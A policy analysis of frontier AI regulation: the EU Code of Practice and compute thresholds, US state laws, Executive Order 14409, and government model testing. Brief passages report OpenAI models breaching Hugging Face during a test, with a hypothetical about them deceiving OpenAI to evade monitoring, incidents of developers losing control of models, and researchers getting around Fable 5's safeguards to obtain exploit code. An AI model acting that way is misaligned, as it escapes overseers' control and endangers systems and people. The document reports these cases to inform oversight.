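Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and model access. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee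 it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must assess for every systemic-risk model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
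- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. A company can't skip the hacking tests just because it built its model for office work.

Testing intensity varies with the stage of development. Signatories run lighter, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. They complete a full assessment before release. For their most capable models, they then update their report to the AI Office at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

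A provider's management still decides how much to spend. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires providers to give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. "Appropriate" is a loose standard, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a team of ten should have been a team of twenty.

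### When a provider can do without outside evaluators

By default, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if an early search finds no suitable evaluators, but they must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal while there are so few independent evaluators.

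Signatories also don't need outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has completed the Code's full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it came out before the Code was published.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
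- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, beyond a negligible margin, on relevant and up-to-date lightweight benchmarks.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

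The same status also excuses a provider from the six-monthly updates if it covers every systemic risk identified for the model.

This relief from outside testing is sensible because qualified testers are scarce. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for relief on manipulation and still need outside testing for hacking. Comparing each risk separately would have mattered for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking score rose far more than its coding score.

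The conditions have two weak points. A model released before the Code can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full process. The comparison also relies on lightweight benchmarks run by the company that benefits from a low score, so the company has a reason not to try hard to elicit the model's full capabilities. The AI Office could reduce both problems by repeating a sample of the comparisons itself.

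The relief also favours established companies, because a developer with a series of its own models always has a reference available. A newcomer would need an open-weight model that meets the conditions, since it can't see enough of a rival's closed model to use that as a reference.

Under the Code, smaller firms may be allowed simpler ways to comply and excused from some reporting, and they can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation. The Code does not excuse them from evaluating a systemic-risk model. This limit is right because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

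### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

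| Original model | Training compute | Modifier becomes provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The substitute rule can be much stricter than the ordinary one. Someone who modified a model as large as Grok 4 and had no way to estimate its training compute would become a provider after using one-fiftieth of the compute that the ordinary rule requires.

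A developer whose changes to an ordinary general-purpose model pass the line has to document only those changes. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the developer must notify the Commission and take on the full testing duties. Modification can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a developer starts from, so adding a third to Qwen's compute would bring the new model's total to about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

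The Commission reasons that the original provider can't foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. It uses a ratio because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third.

The one-third compute threshold probably misses the modifications that matter most. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably took less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o. An outside company that made a similar improvement would stay far below the threshold. So would one that trained an open-weight model on hacking material or stopped it from refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could still argue that the model had changed significantly, because the threshold is only indicative. But it would first have to find out about the change, and a company below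 the threshold has little reason to report it.

### The dispute over 10^25

The EU's threshold comes from 2023. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

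Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. He expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, raising the threshold tenfold would exclude about two-thirds of the models otherwise above it at the end of 2026.

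The Act supports both raising and lowering the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. But Article 51 also requires the Commission to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

Where to set the threshold depends on what the class is for. If the class is only for finding new dangers, a higher threshold has little downside. If it is also for controlling known dangers, a higher threshold would remove models whose abilities were at the frontier a year or two earlier, including some that anyone can download. Controlling known dangers seems closer to the Act's concern with harm to public health and safety.

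Keeping the notification threshold at 10^25 FLOP and making exemptions easier would serve both aims better than simply raising the threshold, because notification is a small burden for a provider. The Commission could publish a benchmark level below which it will normally accept a rebuttal, so that a developer with a mediocre model would know in advance that it could avoid full testing. It would also need benchmarks that bring strong models trained with less compute into scope. That kind of work seems to have been postponed in the February note.

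Neither threshold appears to have changed. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the indicative figure for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that month, mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The systemic-risk duties continue as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU will therefore be enforcing its rules on the most capable models for more than a year before its rules on high-risk uses take effect.

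### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

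Mätzler, who represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. Epoch AI's list had 12 developers with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, so the safety questions may have gone to most companies with systemic-risk models.

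The Office has few people for deeper work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models above the threshold is right, the Office has little choice, because even one full evaluation per model would leave each member of the safety team responsible for about two.

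According to the European Commission, the scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the Office on classification and evaluation methods and can warn it about systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about those incidents on 6 November, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She said formal investigations may follow the information requests.

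The Commission is trying to raise the standard of outside testing, and sent guidance on external evaluation with its August requests. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and on their independence from the provider's management, finances and operations. Strict scoring could disqualify some of the few organisations able to do the work, since many depend on developers for access or computing credits. In the guidelines, the Commission promises to take the immaturity of the field into account.

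The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside testers work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Participants will discuss whether these testers should see internal-only models and incident records, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact what the testers publish.

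## How US state laws combine compute with developer size

Under EU law, a start-up whose model passes the compute threshold has the same basic duty to evaluate it as Google does. Three US states also consider the developer's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes light duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and heavier duties on those who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027.

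These laws require large developers to publish a plan for assessing their models and then follow it. They don't prescribe any test, so each company largely decides how intensively to test.

### The two thresholds

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a frontier developer can count as large even if its model earned nothing.

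The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted soon after the law passed that most of its requirements apply only to developers that cross both the compute and size thresholds, and that only a few models had crossed the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 models would have crossed it by the end of 2026.

Companies that build on someone else's model seem to fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that a company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses a little more compute to train it to hack probably has no duties under SB 53. The EU's one-third rule would not cover that company either, but the Commission could still designate the new model.

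A California Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. Legislators later settled on $500 million. A later Assembly analysis lists this increase among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with dropping independent audits planned for 2030 and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions.

New York narrowed its law in much the same way. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the original RAISE Act had a floor of $100 million in compute costs instead of a revenue threshold, and it covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that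 the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

### The three statutes compared

The table follows the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
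| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| **All frontier developers** | | | |
| Basic report at each release | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Large developers only** | | | |
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
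| Summary of risk assessments at each release | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
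| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million.

### What a developer must test

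All three laws require testing indirectly. A large developer must write a developer safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what protections it then applies. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

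The company must also comply with its framework. A company that commits to three weeks of expert red teaming before each release breaks the law if it skips the red teaming, while one that commits only to an afternoon of automated benchmarks probably complies by running them. Companies therefore have a reason to commit to little, and one that finds its commitments too demanding can weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

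The duties to publish are more definite. At each release, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can comply by reporting that none did, whereas the EU's Code of Practice makes outside testing the default. The summaries still let outsiders compare companies. A company can be fined for a materially false statement unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

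The state learns little about testing from incident reports, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably would not have qualified based on the harm it caused, though it might have if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

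New York leaves developers slightly less discretion. Developers' frameworks must describe their practices "in detail", and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules that add reporting requirements. The office could, for example, make every large developer publish the number of expert-days it spent testing each model. This would show which models received little testing, though it would not set a minimum.

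### What the Illinois audit adds

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication rules, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

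The audit should make it harder for a company to promise tests and then skip them. But it checks compliance, so if a company fully carried out a weak testing plan, the auditor would have to report that it complied. The auditor cannot order more tests, and the Act does not require it to test models itself. Illinois officials receive only a redacted copy of the report.

Auditors may be hard to find because they must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and there are few such experts. The ban on financial interests could also exclude some evaluators that accept free computing credits from developers, depending on how Illinois interprets it. Accounting firms that hire technical specialists might do the audits instead, but they would be better at checking records than at judging whether a biology test was hard enough.

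Even so, the audit will probably matter outside Illinois. A large developer will most likely use one framework for all three states, so an Illinois auditor will in effect also check the developer's promises to California and New York.

### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would go further and make the company the main object of regulation. They accept some role for rules about models and uses, but they want frontier rules to apply based on a company's characteristics, such as its total annual spending on AI research or on compute. The rules would often cover the developer's procedures and activities rather than the properties of one model. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover.

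Some of the risk arises across a company's work rather than in a finished product. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. Poor security puts every model the company owns at risk of theft. Someone who examines only released models, one at a time, will miss much of this risk.

A rule that applies to companies is also less likely to miss a capable model than one that applies to individual models. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a model threshold set between them would have exempted GPT-5, the newer and better model, while a rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered both. A list of companies is also shorter than a list of models, since one developer often has several models above a compute threshold.

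The third attraction is that a threshold based on size spares small developers, who can least afford lawyers and compliance staff. This is the only part of the idea that the states fully adopted in their revenue threshold. The revenue threshold only narrows what the compute threshold covers, because a company must have a frontier model before its size matters, and its framework has to cover only its frontier models. If a large developer trained a specialised hacking model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it could leave that model out of its framework.

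### What revenue misses

Revenue shows that a company can afford to test its models, but it is a poor guide to whether those models are dangerous. A new company can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model before it sells anything. If rental prices keep falling in line with chip performance, renting the chips for a final training run of 10^26 operations will cost around $20 million in 2027, which a company with no revenue could easily raise.

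California's legislators acknowledged in one of SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest measuring companies by their spending on compute, which would track their ability to build a dangerous model better than revenue does. New York's original cost floor was similar. But any spending threshold high enough to exempt most start-ups will also miss some capable ones.

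Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also raises the worry that thresholds create a regulatory cliff. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million must start producing a framework and regular reports and, in Illinois, undergo an audit. I don't expect many companies to turn away customers to avoid this, and the affiliates rule stops a large company from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary. Staying just under the compute threshold of 10^26 operations is easier, particularly for a developer that can distil a stronger model.

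### Two invented developers

Suppose Harrow, a retail group with revenue of $40 billion, trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations to run its shops and then offers the model to other businesses. Pell, a start-up with 40 staff and revenue of $30 million, spends $150 million of its investors' money on compute and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model turns out to be unusually good at hacking, and Pell plans to publish the weights.

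| Duty | Harrow | Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Basic release report in the three states | No | Yes |
| Incident reports in the three states | No | Yes |
| Safety framework and summary of risk assessments | No | No |
| Illinois audit | No | No |
| EU evaluation duties, if it offers the model there | Yes, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Yes, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |

Harrow has no duties in the three states because its model is below the compute threshold. If Harrow later adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and all the duties of a large developer apply.

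Pell must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which requires testing the model's hacking ability. Pell must also report critical incidents and let its safety staff raise concerns without retaliation, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers. New York's original cost threshold would probably have covered Pell.

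If Pell's revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, Pell becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, and its Illinois audit duty starts 90 days later, at the end of March. By then anyone could have downloaded the model. If a large company bought Pell, Pell's status would change at once, because the buyer's revenue for the previous year would count. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that major investors might count as affiliates too. But the statute requires control, so a minority stake alone probably wouldn't be enough.

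Pell is the more worrying case. The states could address it by requiring every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to run a short set of hacking and biology tests before release. These tests would cost a few thousand dollars, which a company that can spend $150 million on compute can afford. Full red teaming and audits could still depend on the developer's size or its results on the short tests.

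### Putting the laws into practice

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the states' choice to mandate transparency. He argues that it is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The pace of change in testing methods supports his argument, since a statute that named the standard benchmarks of 2025 would already need amending. But a legislature can require adequate testing without naming the tests, as the EU has done.

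*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government ways to check their claims. The report calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the state gets enough information about serious incidents. The law is weaker on verification than on trust because it gives no agency the job of testing models. Officials will therefore depend on company reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's willingness to sue.

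Singer and colleagues also treat the choice of which companies to cover, and how detailed frameworks should be, as early decisions with lasting effects. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can change those definitions. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training starts. Revenue meets all three criteria well, but a capability score is hard to apply before training, so the criteria favour the present thresholds even if those thresholds select the wrong models.

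Governor Gavin Newsom called for stricter rules on 18 November 2026, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). He proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a cap on AI self-improvement and emergency powers to shut systems down. Depending on what they contain, the baseline standards could leave developers with fewer decisions about how intensively to test their models.

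### Federal bills and state law

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most developed proposal based on the states' model is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft uses the same compute threshold as the states. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would make the states' approach national and override certain state laws on AI development for three years, while leaving most other state AI laws in place.

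Other bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none had become law by late November. Any bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The Center for Data Innovation considers the 10^26 compute threshold technically arbitrary and wants Congress to replace it with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write the definition and update it regularly. A definition like this would track risk better but would be harder to apply before training.

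President Trump has tried to block state AI laws by executive order, but Mondaq reports that the order has not displaced the states' frontier rules. It also reports that a later order sets a similar, voluntary federal standard. For now the three states' laws work much like a national standard. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law.

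The California and New York laws would also let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own. The Illinois law would accept federal compliance in place of all its requirements, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

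## How government and independent testers choose models

The state laws leave testing to developers. Government institutes and a few nonprofits do most of the outside testing. In the United States and Britain, none of them has a general power to make a developer hand over a model before release, so they choose from the models that developers offer them and those that anyone can download.

### Executive Order 14409

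President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other security and science officials.

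The same section calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, which might include banks or power companies. The government's review can therefore end well before the public gets the model. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Section 3 also bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing.

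A hacking benchmark measures one dangerous capability directly, which a compute threshold can't do. It could identify a specialised model trained with little compute, or one like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking score rose much faster than its coding score. But it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and good at helping people make biological weapons.

Developers also can't plan around the NSA's threshold because it is classified, whereas they can calculate before training whether a model will pass 10^26 operations. Officials share the NSA's threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and most of the developers' staff have no security clearance.

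Officials can use the benchmark to rank only the models they have, so developers make the first selection. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic decides which of its models meet that description. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly.

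### The summer of 2026

Before the framework was ready, the government had already intervened in two major releases.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends all access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
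| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

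Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could easily check it. If the result is right, suspending Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit attackers.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The order's benchmark would not have filled this gap even if it had been ready, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and a test of raw capability would give both the same result. The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough, and the government would have needed a separate standard to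 judge that.

CAISI, the government's main testing centre, appears to have tested the model days before the suspension, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

OpenAI's release went more smoothly. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the launch. It did not expect the government to approve each early customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and objected to making such a process the long-term default. A 13-day delay is a small drawback if testers used the time well, but the government has published nothing that would show whether they did.

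Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is not really voluntary, because a developer that saw Anthropic lose its newest products for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a request. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set rules for such restrictions, including disclosure and court review. It's hard to know how much the threat affected OpenAI, which was already cooperating before the suspension. Still, the basic argument is sound, because an official who can suspend a product has considerable power over a "voluntary" test.

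### A framework kept private

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Unlike the benchmark, the framework isn't classified. It was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs.

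Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine the product and safeguards that customers will get, but it does little to cover the months when a company is already using the model internally. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model that was still being tested.

OpenAI has since put a stronger model through the review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part, as CBS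 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out, so outsiders cannot count how many models the government has reviewed.

### The case for secrecy and for a public screen

Some secrecy makes tests better. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen. Secret questions also make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them. A serious hacking test may include unfixed software flaws that attackers could exploit if the test were published.

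These are good reasons to hide the questions and detailed results, but not the procedure, such as how long a review can last or how a developer can contest it. The only argument a White House official gave Axios was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes using public criteria to select models for classified testing. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered its rules, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish a compute or capability threshold and update it as models change. Developers would know to expect a review if their model exceeded the threshold.

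De Mooy would also require:

- a maximum length for each review, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power
- written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal
- annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided

A public screen would also let outsiders see when a developer should have submitted a model and didn't. Its weakness is that developers could aim for models that fall just below it, so officials should sometimes test models that don't meet it. Compute alone would be a poor screen. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster models, so a compute threshold might well have missed this one. A short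 public hacking test would probably have identified it.

Another problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security experience, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, which is limited in a 30-day review, but outside experts could catch the agency's mistakes.

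### How CAISI selects models

The US government's civilian testers work at NIST, the national standards institute. Their centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

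CAISI gets most unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to existing partners Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, though that figure may include several evaluations of the same model. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

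When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, it told the centre to study how people adopt and use rival countries' AI systems and to look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A Chinese model can therefore deserve a close look because many Americans use it, even if it is much less capable than the leading models.

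The centre also works on dangers outside the NSA's benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with the centre, which chose the subject, and ran it on about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Because DualChem can be run on this many models, testers could use it as a capability screen for chemical risks, then test the highest-scoring models more fully.

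Outsiders can no longer follow the centre's choices. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

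### The UK AI Security Institute

Money also limits how many models the American centre can test. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff.

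AISI examined just over 30 advanced models in about two years. It gets closed models before release only when the developer agrees, but it can download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, as soon as they come out. It used both kinds of access to compare the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models.

The developers' reports suggest that this work is useful. According to Transformer, the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The American testers may have found weaknesses too and reported them privately.

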